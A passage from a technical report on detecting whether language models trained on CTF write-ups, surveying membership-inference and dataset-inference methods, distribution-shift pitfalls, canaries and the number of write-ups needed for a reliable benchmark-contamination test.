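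At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the zlib test flagged only 28% of members on average. It flagged 13% of members in the groups from pre-training, the stage where most write-ups on the web would enter the data.

Detection was more accurate on larger models, but the improvement was small at the largest size. The average AUC for the unsupervised methods was 0.56 at 1 billion parameters, 0.58 at 7 billion, 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The AUC for the best methods rose from 0.61 to 0.68, then by only 0.01 at the largest size. Detection may therefore not become easy on much larger commercial models, though nobody has run a comparable test on those.

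When the researchers repeated parts of the experiment on two model families from outside the OLMo project, the five best methods stayed within 0.04 of their results for OLMo 2 models of similar size. Selecting the members at random instead of matching them changed some AUCs by up to 0.42, a problem the next section discusses.

All four OLMo 2 models had been post-trained, so the results reflect models much like the ones people use. Heavier training in step-by-step reasoning can further weaken the signal from earlier training.

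### Why some maths problems are easy to detect

Maths problems are the one large exception to these averages. Shi and colleagues compared results across different kinds of text for the eight methods with an overall AUC of at least 0.60. These methods averaged 0.86 on three sets of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. The table gives their average AUC for ten of the benchmark's thirteen kinds of text, and the average number of times each member appeared in the training data.

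| Kind of text | Copies in training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Maths web pages | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Python code | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| Maths Stack Exchange posts | 6.00 | 0.61 |
| General web pages | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Java code | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| MATH problems, post-training | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K problems, mid-training | 6.00 | 0.88 |
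| GSM8K problems, post-training | 1.25 | 0.90 |

GSM8K is a dataset of school-level word problems, and MATH is a harder set of competition problems. Detection of GSM8K was almost perfect in the larger models. On the 13-billion-parameter model, zlib correctly flagged 97% of the mid-training members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members.

Mathematical content, training stage and number of copies don't explain why the GSM8K problems were easier to detect. Maths web pages and forum posts were about as hard to detect as other text. Stack Exchange posts and the first set of GSM8K problems both came from mid-training. The GSM8K problems and the Stack Exchange posts each appeared six times, but their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.61, respectively. General web pages appeared nine times and scored only 0.62.

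This is consistent with the evidence that training on the same text more often can make it easier to detect, because differences between kinds of text have a larger effect. The count of copies may also miss rewritten versions of a problem, which would give the model extra training on that problem.

Shi and colleagues describe the effect as occurring with "curated" data, meaning problems written or assembled for a dataset instead of collected from the web. They show that the effect exists but not what causes it. One plausible cause is the problems' rigid format. If every problem has a similar length, style and difficulty, a slightly lower loss on the members stands out. Natural variation between forum posts can easily hide a difference of the same size.

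### Which results apply to write-ups?

None of these benchmarks has a separate category for CTF write-ups, so any figure for write-ups is an inference from results on similar text. An ordinary write-up seems much closer to a Stack Overflow post than to a GSM8K problem. Write-ups and Stack Overflow posts both mix explanation with code and error messages, come from many authors and have no fixed format. On Stack Overflow, the best method was zlib, with an average AUC of 0.65, rising to 0.70 for the largest model.

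For the two Stack Exchange sources together, the zlib test flagged 14% of members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members. If the same rates held for write-ups, the test would miss 86% of those a model had trained on, so a low score would be almost no evidence that the model had not trained on a particular write-up.

Write-ups could be somewhat easier to detect than forum posts. Many are longer than the Stack Overflow posts in OLMO-DETECT, which averaged about 500 tokens, and they contain more of the addresses and encoded strings that can reveal that a text was used in training. But the forum posts appeared six times in training, which may be more often than a typical write-up does. An AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 is a reasonable guess for write-ups that entered the training data through a web crawl, though a direct measurement could differ.

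The results for source code fit this range. Zlib scored 0.62 on Python and 0.67 on Java, and the best score for either language was 0.73, from a different method on Java. The samples are unusual, though. OLMo 2's developers had removed code files in which one word made up more than 30% of the text, and Shi and colleagues chose files near the developers' limits, so their benchmark contains very repetitive code. It also has only 56 Java files on each side of those limits.

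Other work on code has produced higher AUCs. SERSEM, which won the 2026 Poisoned Chalice competition that Katzy and colleagues describe, reached about 0.79 on StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. But it needs the model's internal activations, which the developers of most commercial models don't share.

The 0.79 is also hard to compare with the OLMo 2 results because the model and the files were different. The choice of unseen files can greatly change a result for code. In the experiment on the Pile, Duan and colleagues raised zlib's AUC on GitHub code from 0.690 to 0.908 just by choosing unseen files that had less in common with the training data. If the unseen files in a code benchmark come from different projects, years or licences than the seen ones, part of a high score may reflect those differences. So a tester shouldn't expect an AUC of 0.79 on write-ups, even for an open-weight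 model.

The curated maths results may be relevant when a developer has deliberately collected write-ups. If the developer converted them to a uniform format and trained on them late or repeatedly, they might be much easier to detect. However, the tester would need the text in the form the developer used, which in a project like Cyber-Zero means the simulated sessions, not the players' original write-ups.

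## How can seen and unseen write-ups be compared fairly?

A likelihood test's score means little without the scores the same model gives to write-ups it never trained on. When a model's training data is secret, the only write-ups certain to be unseen are those published after the training cut-off. Comparing these with write-ups from before the cut-off can produce a high AUC even when the test has detected nothing about training.

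### How write-ups change over time

Suppose a model's training cut-off is the end of 2023, and its developer removed every write-up from the training data. A tester who doesn't know about the removal collects 200 write-ups from 2022 and 200 from 2025. Many of the older ones contain the banner of LampScan 2.1, the invented tool from earlier, which appears on thousands of ordinary web pages in the training data. The newer ones contain the banner of LampScan 4.0, which came out in 2024 and lists different options. The model predicts the old banner better, so the older write-ups have a lower loss and look like members, even though all 400 write-ups are non-members.

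A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the two groups that has nothing to do with training. In write-ups, it can arise, for example, when libraries rename their functions, players move to new versions of Python, or organisers take up new subjects such as attacks on chatbots. More players also now use language models to help them write, which could have the opposite effect from the banner. AI-written prose may be easy for a language model to predict, which would make the newer write-ups look like members.

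### Classifiers that never query the model

Researchers have made this mistake repeatedly with other kinds of text. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published test sets. For each one they built a "blind" classifier, which uses only the texts, without querying the model. It can't detect training, so on a fair test set it should do no better than guessing. It beat the best published membership test on all eight sets.

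| Test set | Measure | Best membership test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | Members found at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one month | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
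| Preprints, one month against the next | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA comes from the team that introduced Min-K%. Its members are pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 or later. Das and colleagues first called a passage a member whenever the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. This found 52.3% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best membership test, Min-K%++. A bag-of-words classifier, which looks at which words a text contains and ignores their order, found 94.7%.

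The shift can also come from formatting. The Project Gutenberg set contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members are about equally old. But the non-members were added to the website later, when links in its standard preface ended in .html instead of .htm. Small differences like this were enough for the classifier to find more than half of the members. Write-ups probably have the same problem, because blogs and CTF websites change their page templates.

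Narrowing the time gap helps. In the last row of the table, the members are preprints from February 2023 and the non-members are from March 2023. The March papers were still about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference. But finding 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate is not far from guessing, so most of the shift had gone. A tester could try the same with write-ups, but one month on each side of a cut-off would contain only a few competitions, each with its own themes and organisers.

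These results show that the test sets cannot separate the effect of a text's date from real traces of training. The membership tests may still have detected such traces, because a test could use both.

A test set that holds the topic constant gives some idea of how much the scores depended on topic differences between seen and unseen texts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. The members were the versions online at the end of 2016, and the non-members were versions from 2024 or later whose length differed by no more than 20%. For Meta's LLaMA-65B, plain loss had an AUC of 0.74 on an ordinary before-and-after set and 0.57 on the matched versions. For GPT-4, which returns only text, the AUC of a completion test fell from 0.84 to 0.57. Part of the drop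 may be because a revised summary can keep sentences from the old one, which would make the non-members look partly like members.

### A shift can raise one score and lower another

Evidence from OLMo 2 shows that a distribution shift does not always make tests look too accurate, so a tester cannot treat a reported AUC as an upper limit. For a second version of OLMO-DETECT, Shi and colleagues kept the non-members and replaced the carefully matched members with randomly chosen ones. They still matched the number and total length of the texts, but not their quality, dates or vocabulary. This produced a real shift in seven of the nine groups of texts.

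Each of the 14 unsupervised methods had scores that changed significantly on at least three of the seven groups. The largest change for each method ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, with a mean of 0.22. On OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics, the shift raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered zlib's by 0.31. With matched members, zlib had scored 0.56 and 0.57 on the two smallest models. A fall of 0.31 would take those scores to about 0.25, and a score that far below 0.5 means the method usually ranks non-members above members.

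Shi and colleagues do not explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, but repetitive text is one possible explanation. If the random members were more repetitive, the model would predict them better, and their lower loss would make them look like members. They would also compress to fewer bits, which could raise their zlib score and make them look like non-members. Write-ups could easily produce the same effect because they vary a lot in how much repetitive tool output they contain.

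A tester therefore can't correct for a shift by subtracting a fixed amount from the AUC. Choosing the method with the highest AUC on a badly matched set is also risky, because that method may be the one that responds most to the shift.

### The argument that the error rate is unknowable

If a likelihood test gives a write-up a very high score on a commercial model, a tester would want to know the test's false positive rate before concluding that the model trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can know this rate. They focus mainly on lawsuits, in which an author must convince a judge that a developer used a particular text.

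Their argument starts from what the false-positive rate should mean for a single text:

false-positive rate = chance that the test calls the write-up a member, if the developer trained the model on the same data without it.

The chance that the test flags a write-up the model never saw comes from the random parts of training, such as the order of the texts. Measuring this chance would require training the model many times without the write-up and counting how often the test still flagged it. Hayes and colleagues could do something similar only because they trained small models themselves.

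Testers usually estimate the false-positive rate from the share of other unseen texts that the test flags. Distribution shift can make this estimate wrong, but Zhang and colleagues show that it can be wrong even without such a shift. Suppose that, through luck in training, half of all models that never saw a certain write-up still predict it extremely well, while every model predicts all other unseen write-ups badly. The true false-positive rate for that write-up is 50%, but the estimate from the other write-ups would be zero.

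Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off can only support claims about texts from that short period. The stated cut-off may also be wrong, and some developers add newer text in later stages of training. A developer may have collected some sources long before the cut-off, so the supposed members might never have been in the data. For example, a model with a cut-off of December 2023 could have been trained on a 2022 copy of a CTF website, which would not include write-ups published in late 2023.

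Comparing a published write-up with its unpublished drafts keeps the author and subject the same, but the final version is usually more polished, and publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second problem by supposing that J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have picked "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because that name appears in so many reviews and encyclopedia articles.

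This last objection matters less for contamination than for copyright. If other players quoted a write-up and the model trained on their pages, the original author may have no claim that the developer used it. But the model could still have learned the solution, which is what matters when interpreting a benchmark score.

The rest of the argument seems sound for its purpose. A tester who reports a 1% false-positive rate for one write-up on a commercial model relies on an assumption about how similar the comparison texts are. If the tester states that assumption, many researchers would accept the score as evidence about a benchmark, even if it would not satisfy a court.

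### Which remedies work for write-ups?

Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a canary, a random string that an author adds to a text before publishing it. The author picks the string from a set of *N* equally likely candidates and later ranks all *N* by how well the model predicts them. If the tester reports training only when the published string is among the top *k*, then

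false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*.

If the model never trained on the string or on anything influenced by it, its ranking doesn't depend on the author's choice. At most *k* candidates can be in the top *k*, and each was equally likely to be the published one. With 1,000 candidates and *k* = 10, the published string therefore has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 10. This bound doesn't require retraining the model or finding comparable texts.

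Players and organisers could add canaries to future write-ups, preferably where people are unlikely to read and repeat them. Old write-ups don't have canaries, but some contain randomly generated strings. Operating systems often randomise where a program sits in memory, so an address such as `0x7c41d09be320` (an invented example) may be partly random. A tester could generate 9,999 alternatives that differ only in the random digits and check whether the model ranks the real address first. By luck alone, this would happen at most once in 10,000 times. If the tester tried 50 addresses and reported only the best result, the limit would rise to 0.5%. If the real address didn't rank first, that would be only weak evidence that the model hadn't been trained on the write-up. Flags with random endings are less useful for this test because they also appear in other write-ups and in benchmark files.

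Watermarking is another option, but it is impractical here. A write-up's author uses software that slightly favours words from a secret list, and a model trained on enough of this text starts to use those words more often too. Zhang and colleagues cite work that could detect this when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark. One player's write-ups would make up far less than 5% of a web crawl, and existing write-ups have no watermark.

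The remaining option is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. This works on old write-ups and needs no token probabilities. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of those continuations. The rate is close to zero for several sentences of a player's own prose, but not for standard exploit code, which may have only a few plausible continuations.

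### Finding write-ups in open training data

Testers still need known cases to measure how well a likelihood test works on write-ups. Some models have public training data that can be searched for such cases. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for 46 terabytes of text, available through a website and a programming interface. It covers the Pile, DCLM-baseline (a filtered web collection), and three web snapshots from January to March 2025. The engine counts exact copies of a string and retrieves the documents that contain it.

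To check a longer text, Xu and colleagues take a 50-character string starting at each word and calculate

η = strings found at least once in the collection / all strings taken from the text.

They call a text clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. They designed these thresholds for benchmark questions. Write-ups need more care because they contain standard material that can raise η even if the write-up itself is not in the collection. Suppose a write-up yields 400 strings, of which 300 come from tool output, standard code and the challenge description, and 100 from the player's own prose. If the collection contains all the standard material but not the write-up, η is 75%, just below the threshold for dirty, but it is zero when calculated on the prose alone.

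A tester should therefore apply the formula to the prose and read the matching documents. Write-ups with η of at least 80% are likely members, those below 20% are likely non-members, and the tester can leave out the rest. The search finds only exact matches, so a changed line break or quotation mark can hide a copy. Searching for several short, unusual phrases as well helps find such copies.

A write-up in a web snapshot isn't necessarily a member, because developers filter snapshots before training. The Pile is more useful because the Pythia models trained on it, but its text dates from 2020 or earlier, so it can't contain write-ups of Cybench's competitions, which took place from 2022 onwards. To confirm that a write-up is a non-member, the tester has to search everything the model trained on, so searching DCLM-baseline alone isn't enough for models trained on several collections.

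Even with a complete search, seen and unseen write-ups may differ. A write-up may have been left out of the training data because its blog blocked crawlers or its text failed a quality filter, and write-ups excluded for these reasons may be unusual in other ways.

Das and colleagues recommend a source that largely avoids this. DataComp-LM, a public research project, collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and drew smaller pools from it at random, so chance determined which write-ups ended up in each pool. One of its models, with 6.9 billion parameters, used a pool containing 3.3% of the full collection. If the full collection contained 3,000 write-ups, about 100 would be in that pool and the others could serve as non-members. The project's researchers filtered the pool before training, so the tester would have to apply the same filter to both groups. The tester would also need to check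 that no copy of a non-member was in the pool under another address.

### Training a model on half of the write-ups

A tester can also create known cases by training a model on some write-ups and holding back others. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) contaminated ten open-weight models this way with five question-answering benchmarks, to test whether rewriting a benchmark's questions removes the advantage of having seen them. Their two training recipes would also work for write-ups.

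In the mild recipe, which is meant to represent accidental contamination, Sun and colleagues repeat the benchmark three times, mix it with 20,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, and train for one epoch. In the intensive recipe, they train on the benchmark alone for three epochs, as a developer who wants to cheat would. They confirmed that benchmark accuracy rose and that the models' ability to predict unrelated text stayed about the same.

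The tester would collect write-ups published after the model's training cut-off, train the model on a random half, and hold out the rest. The random split removes systematic differences between the halves, whether in date, writing style, or something the tester hasn't thought of. Write-ups of the same challenge should all go into the same half, or the model will learn the solutions in the held-out write-ups during training.

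A fair comparison should start with write-ups that the model has not already seen. Sun and colleagues checked most of their benchmarks with three contamination tests, including Min-K%, and rejected 4 of 14 candidate models. Because these tests miss many texts that were in the training data, passing them is weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark. Their fifth benchmark, RepliQA, gives a stronger guarantee because its questions are about invented people and events and it was not released until December 2024.

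The main drawback is that even the mild recipe exposes the model to the text much more heavily than a web crawl would. The benchmarks had between 817 and 1,319 questions, so after three repetitions they made up about 11% to 17% of the training examples. They also came at the end of training, and later texts are generally easier to detect. A likelihood test that works well on such a model could still fail on a write-up that appeared once, in the middle of pre-training. A failure on such a model would be more informative than a success, because a test that can't detect three recent copies probably won't detect a single older one.

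The Cyber-Zero models already come with a known set of write-ups, though only in the form of simulated sessions.

### Matching the groups and checking the match

When chance didn't decide which write-ups the model saw, the tester has to make the groups similar by choosing carefully. The most useful properties to match are probably these:

- **Competition.** Write-ups from the same event share a date, an organiser and many of the same tools.
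- **Category.** Write-ups of cryptography challenges contain long numbers, while those about memory errors contain addresses and program dumps.
- **Length.** The zlib score depends directly on it, and the 20% limit that Hallinan and colleagues used is a reasonable start.
- **Author.** Many players have a personal template, favourite tools and a recognisable style.

Two write-ups of the same challenge may be too similar for a fair comparison. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often misclassify non-members that closely resemble a member. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar texts that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on. An unseen write-up could therefore score highly because the model trained on another player's account of the same challenge. A write-up of a different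 challenge from the same competition and category is usually a better control.

It is hard to match write-ups on both author and date. If a crawler copied a player's whole blog in 2023, every earlier post may be a member and every later one a non-member. It may then be better to match on date and let the authors differ, provided both groups include many authors.

The tester should then run a blind classifier. Das and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%. For the small sets, they repeated this with different splits. For write-ups, all texts by one author or from one competition should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier may only be recognising the author. When Das and colleagues kept authors separate on BookMIA, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, which still showed a large shift.

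An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring only if there are enough write-ups. With 50 in each group, a classifier guessing at random will score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of cases. With 500 in each, the range narrows to about 0.46 to 0.54. The AUC can also hide a few texts that are very easy to classify. In one set of image captions, members and non-members were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but some members contained characters that were almost absent from the non-members. Das and colleagues used short character sequences to find 8.9% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate. A tester should therefore check the share of members found at a low false-positive rate as well as the AUC.

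A bag-of-words classifier also misses differences in how predictable the texts are, which a likelihood test measures. An older language model whose training ended before any of the write-ups came out can help check for these differences. It should give both groups similar scores, and a clear difference would reveal a shift that the words alone did not show. This check works best for newer write-ups, and an old model may predict code too poorly to detect every difference.

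### From an open model to a closed one

Suppose a tester has done all this on an open model and found an AUC of 0.65 for write-ups. How much of that result applies to a commercial model?

The general level of accuracy may carry over fairly well to other models. On ordinary web text, the OLMo 2 results were close to those for other open models of similar size. The results differed more between OLMo 2 and its successor, OLMo 3, on maths problems that both had trained on. The five best methods averaged an AUC of 0.87 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.97 on the OLMo 3 model of the same size. Shi and colleagues think OLMo 3 probably memorises more.

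The same amount of contamination can also affect models very differently. After the mild recipe, accuracy on RepliQA rose by 0.8 percentage points for Falcon3-10B and by 83.1 for Yi-1.5-34B. Accuracy gains don't directly measure detectability, but a gap this large suggests that models may retain different amounts of the same write-up.

Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. Sun and colleagues calculated Min-K% scores for a set of school science questions on models they judged to be uncontaminated. The average was −6.41 for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and −8.45 for Falcon3-10B. A threshold of −7.5 would have labelled a question with the average score a member for Phi-3-medium and a non-member for Falcon3-10B.

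Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a low false-positive rate on open models offers no insight into production models. That seems too strong when the goal is to choose a method. If a test does no better than guessing on write-ups that an open model is known to have trained on, the tester has little reason to trust it on a closed one. But they are right that the tester can't quote the open model's false-positive rate as if it were the closed model's. The tester has to set a threshold for the closed model using that model's own scores on write-ups it can't have seen, usually ones from after its cut-off. This brings back the distribution shift, which the tester can reduce by matching but not remove. The tester can then use the blind classifier to see how much is left.

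## Does testing many write-ups together help?

A likelihood test with an AUC of 0.65 is wrong too often to settle whether a model trained on one write-up. Testers can get a firmer answer by testing a whole set, such as write-ups of every challenge in a benchmark. Each score contains a little information about training and a lot of noise, and averaging many scores reduces the noise. But the answer applies to the set and not to any one challenge, and averaging also makes the test more sensitive to any distribution shift between the write-ups and their controls.

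### How weak scores add up

Suppose that a test's scores are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for members and non-members, and that members score *d* standard deviations higher on average. The AUC then determines the gap:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2), so *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

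The average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation √*n* times smaller than that of a single score, while the gap between the mean scores of members and non-members stays the same. If the AUC for single texts is 0.58, the average score of 25 members is higher than that of 25 non-members about 84% of the time. With 100 texts in each group, this rises to about 98%.

### Dataset inference

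Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned this idea into a test. The tester needs a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, and a validation set of similar texts that the model has certainly not seen. The test then has five steps:

1. Split both sets at random into parts A and B.
2. Compute many likelihood scores for each text in part A. Maini and colleagues used 52, many of them near-duplicates, including loss, Min-K%, zlib and comparisons with altered copies.
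3. Fit a linear model that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for validation texts. It gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two sets.
4. Use these weights to calculate a single number for each text in part B.
5. Run a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to check whether the suspect texts in part B have a lower average than the validation texts.

The split into two parts is necessary because a model with 52 weights could find a chance difference between almost any two sets of texts. A chance difference found in part A is unlikely to recur in part B.

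The t-test gives a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set and the two sets were otherwise alike. Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random splits and combined the results:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

The combined p-value is never lower than the largest of the ten, so one lucky split cannot produce a positive result. Ten p-values of 0.05 would combine to 0.40, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.1.

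They tested the method on Pythia models, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each of 20 parts of the Pile. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. They got no false positives when they compared two halves of the held-out text, which the model had never seen. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The most useful scores varied with the kind of text, which is why the weights are fitted anew each time.

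In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) repeated the test on four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, using four likelihood scores instead of 52. The test was correct in 28 of 32 cases. It detected training on Stack Exchange posts, which resemble write-ups, at every model size. In the four cases it got wrong, it failed to detect training on general web pages.

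These tests need token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version for models that return only text, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the model.

### From paragraphs to collections

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how often a pooled test would be right, which a p-value does not show, by adapting dataset inference to texts of different sizes and calculating an AUC for each size. They learned the weights for ten scores from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, which a tester of a closed model would not have. They then compared the scores of all passages in a document or collection with those of known non-members.

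The table gives their AUCs for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. A paragraph here is a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over five repetitions.

| Unit tested | Scientific preprints | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paragraph | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Document | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.01 |
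| 500 documents | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.34 | 0.84 ± 0.13 |

The result for preprints is impressive, but the Hacker News result varied greatly between repetitions. One likely reason is that the researchers had too few held-out documents to form separate collections, so they drew 1,000 overlapping collections. If the available documents happened to be unusual, most of the collections would have been unusual in the same way.

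The results most relevant to write-ups are less encouraging. The AUC was 0.69 for collections of 500 Stack Exchange documents and 0.50, no better than guessing, for collections of 500 GitHub files. Pooling can only strengthen a signal that exists in the individual passages, and Puerto and colleagues found that it helped only when the AUC for single paragraphs was above about 0.51.

The tests also worked better on long documents, which contain more passages to average. The preprints averaged about 14,000 tokens, while documents of only three paragraphs were too short for document-level pooling to work. Most write-ups are probably closer in length to the three-paragraph documents, so a tester would have to pool across write-ups.

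Pooling works much better on texts used in later training. After Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model on extra Wikipedia pages for four epochs, the AUC was above 0.9 for collections of just 100 pages. For a model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets, the AUC was 0.79 for a single question and 0.99 for sets of 20. If a developer fine-tuned a model directly on write-ups, testing a small set of them might therefore be enough to detect it.

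### How many write-ups would a tester need?

The normal model above gives a rough answer. Assume that the texts are independent, that the tester chose a single score in advance, and that the test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Power is the chance that the test detects training that did take place. For 80% power, the number of write-ups in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*² ≈ 12.4 / *d*²,

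where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a one-sided 5% test and for 80% power.

| AUC for one write-up | Gap in standard deviations | Write-ups needed in each group | Power with 40 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | about 9,800 | 7% |
| 0.58 | 0.29 | 152 | 36% |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 42 | 79% |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 29 | 91% |

Shi and colleagues found that unsupervised methods had an average AUC of 0.58 on OLMo 2, and the best had 0.68. One write-up for each of Cybench's 40 tasks would be enough for the best method but far too few for an average one. On Stack Overflow posts the best method reached 0.65, and at that AUC 40 write-ups would be just short of the target. NYU CTF Bench's 200 challenges would be enough even at 0.58 if each has a write-up, but InterCode-CTF's 100 would be too few at that AUC.

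Using more unseen write-ups as controls helps a little. With an unlimited supply of them, the tester would need half as many suspect write-ups, but would still need 76 at an AUC of 0.58.

The number of write-ups needed is probably higher than the table shows. Dataset inference uses some of the texts to fit its weights, so those texts can't be used in the final comparison. The model may also have trained on only some of the write-ups. If it trained on half of them, the gap between the averages halves and the number needed roughly quadruples, from 152 to about 600. Puerto and colleagues saw a similar effect in their fine-tuned model. The test still recognised a set of training questions when a fifth of the questions were unseen, but it was right only half of the time when half were unseen.

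A low p-value from testing 40 write-ups together doesn't show which ones the model trained on, so the tester can't use it to decide which challenges to remove from the benchmark. The model may have trained on all 40, or it may have memorised ten thoroughly and never seen the rest. Testing smaller groups gives a more specific answer but reduces power. Cybench's four competitions contribute ten tasks each on average, and with ten write-ups in each group, even an AUC of 0.68 gives only 43% power.

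### Several write-ups of one challenge

A tester could try to get past 152 by collecting four write-ups of each Cybench task, for a total of 160. But write-ups of the same challenge share its description, its source code and usually its solution method. If the model learned these from the benchmark's public files, it may predict all four write-ups well. Their scores are then correlated, so four of them provide less evidence than four write-ups of different challenges would.

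A standard correction from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent texts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ),

where *m* is the number of write-ups per challenge and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two write-ups of the same challenge. If ρ were 0.5, the 160 write-ups would be worth 64 independent ones. Collecting more would not help much, because 40 challenges could never be worth more than 80.

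Ignoring this can produce false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group, then used dataset inference to compare the other two, neither of which the model had seen. With five passages from each post, the test gave a false positive, with a p-value of 0.002. With 10 to 25, the p-value was below 0.001.

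Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to small differences in subject between the posts, which become easier to detect as more passages come from each one. The t-test makes this worse because it treats passages from the same post as independent evidence. A safer procedure for write-ups is to average the scores for each challenge and run the t-test on those averages, so that the sample size is the number of challenges.

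### Why a larger set can be less safe

Averaging cannot remove a distribution shift, because the shift pushes most of the scores in the same direction. Suppose a model trained on none of the write-ups, but the older ones are slightly easier to predict, which gives an AUC of 0.53. Under the same assumptions as before, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would give a false positive 12% of the time with 40 write-ups in each group, 52% with 500, and 96% with 2,000. A blind classifier could easily miss a shift this small, even with 500 texts in each group.

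Zarzecki and colleagues found errors of this kind on OLMo 2. They used each benchmark's training questions as the suspect set and its test questions as the validation set. Dataset inference correctly detected training on GSM8K at all three model sizes they tried. But it also gave false positives for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and DROP, a reading benchmark, neither of which OLMo 2 had trained on. They suggest that the training and test questions differed in difficulty, style or construction.

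Better controls may be impossible to obtain. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that a dataset's source may no longer be available to sample from. A competition that ended in 2022 is one example. Zhao and colleagues propose generating the controls instead. They train a language model on part of the suspect set and have it write new endings for the remaining texts. They then check whether likelihood scores help distinguish real endings from generated ones, beyond what a classifier can do from the text alone.

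This method needs far more text than a CTF benchmark can supply. Zarzecki and colleagues found that with 2,000 documents from each source, it gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases, because the generated endings were too easy to recognise. It was right in 23 of 32 cases when the generators were trained on nearly all the available text.

### Adding an example to the prompt

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no validation set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, based it on the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict other texts from that dataset. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what it has memorised. For each text *x*, the tester computes

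Δ(*x*) = mean log-probability of *x* after another text from the set − mean log-probability of *x* alone.

The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts for which Δ is negative. For example, a write-up whose mean log-probability rises from −1.20 alone to −1.12 after another write-up has a Δ of +0.08, so it does not count towards the score. A write-up that falls from −0.90 to −0.95 has a Δ of −0.05, so it does count. If 26 of 40 write-ups have a negative Δ, the score is 65%.

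Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning. About 100 texts gave a stable score, but Cybench has fewer tasks than that. In their main experiment, CoDeC separated datasets that the models had trained on from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib. However, the unseen datasets were recent benchmarks, news and websites, while the training datasets were standard collections, so the two groups differed in more than whether the models had trained on them.

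CoDeC did much worse when Zarzecki and colleagues compared training and held-out texts from the same source. It gave high scores to both in all 32 cases on Pythia, so it was wrong about every held-out set. Zawalski and colleagues also found that training a model on some MMLU questions raised the CoDeC score for MMLU questions it had not seen. A model trained on many other write-ups could therefore get a high score on Cybench write-ups without having seen any of them.

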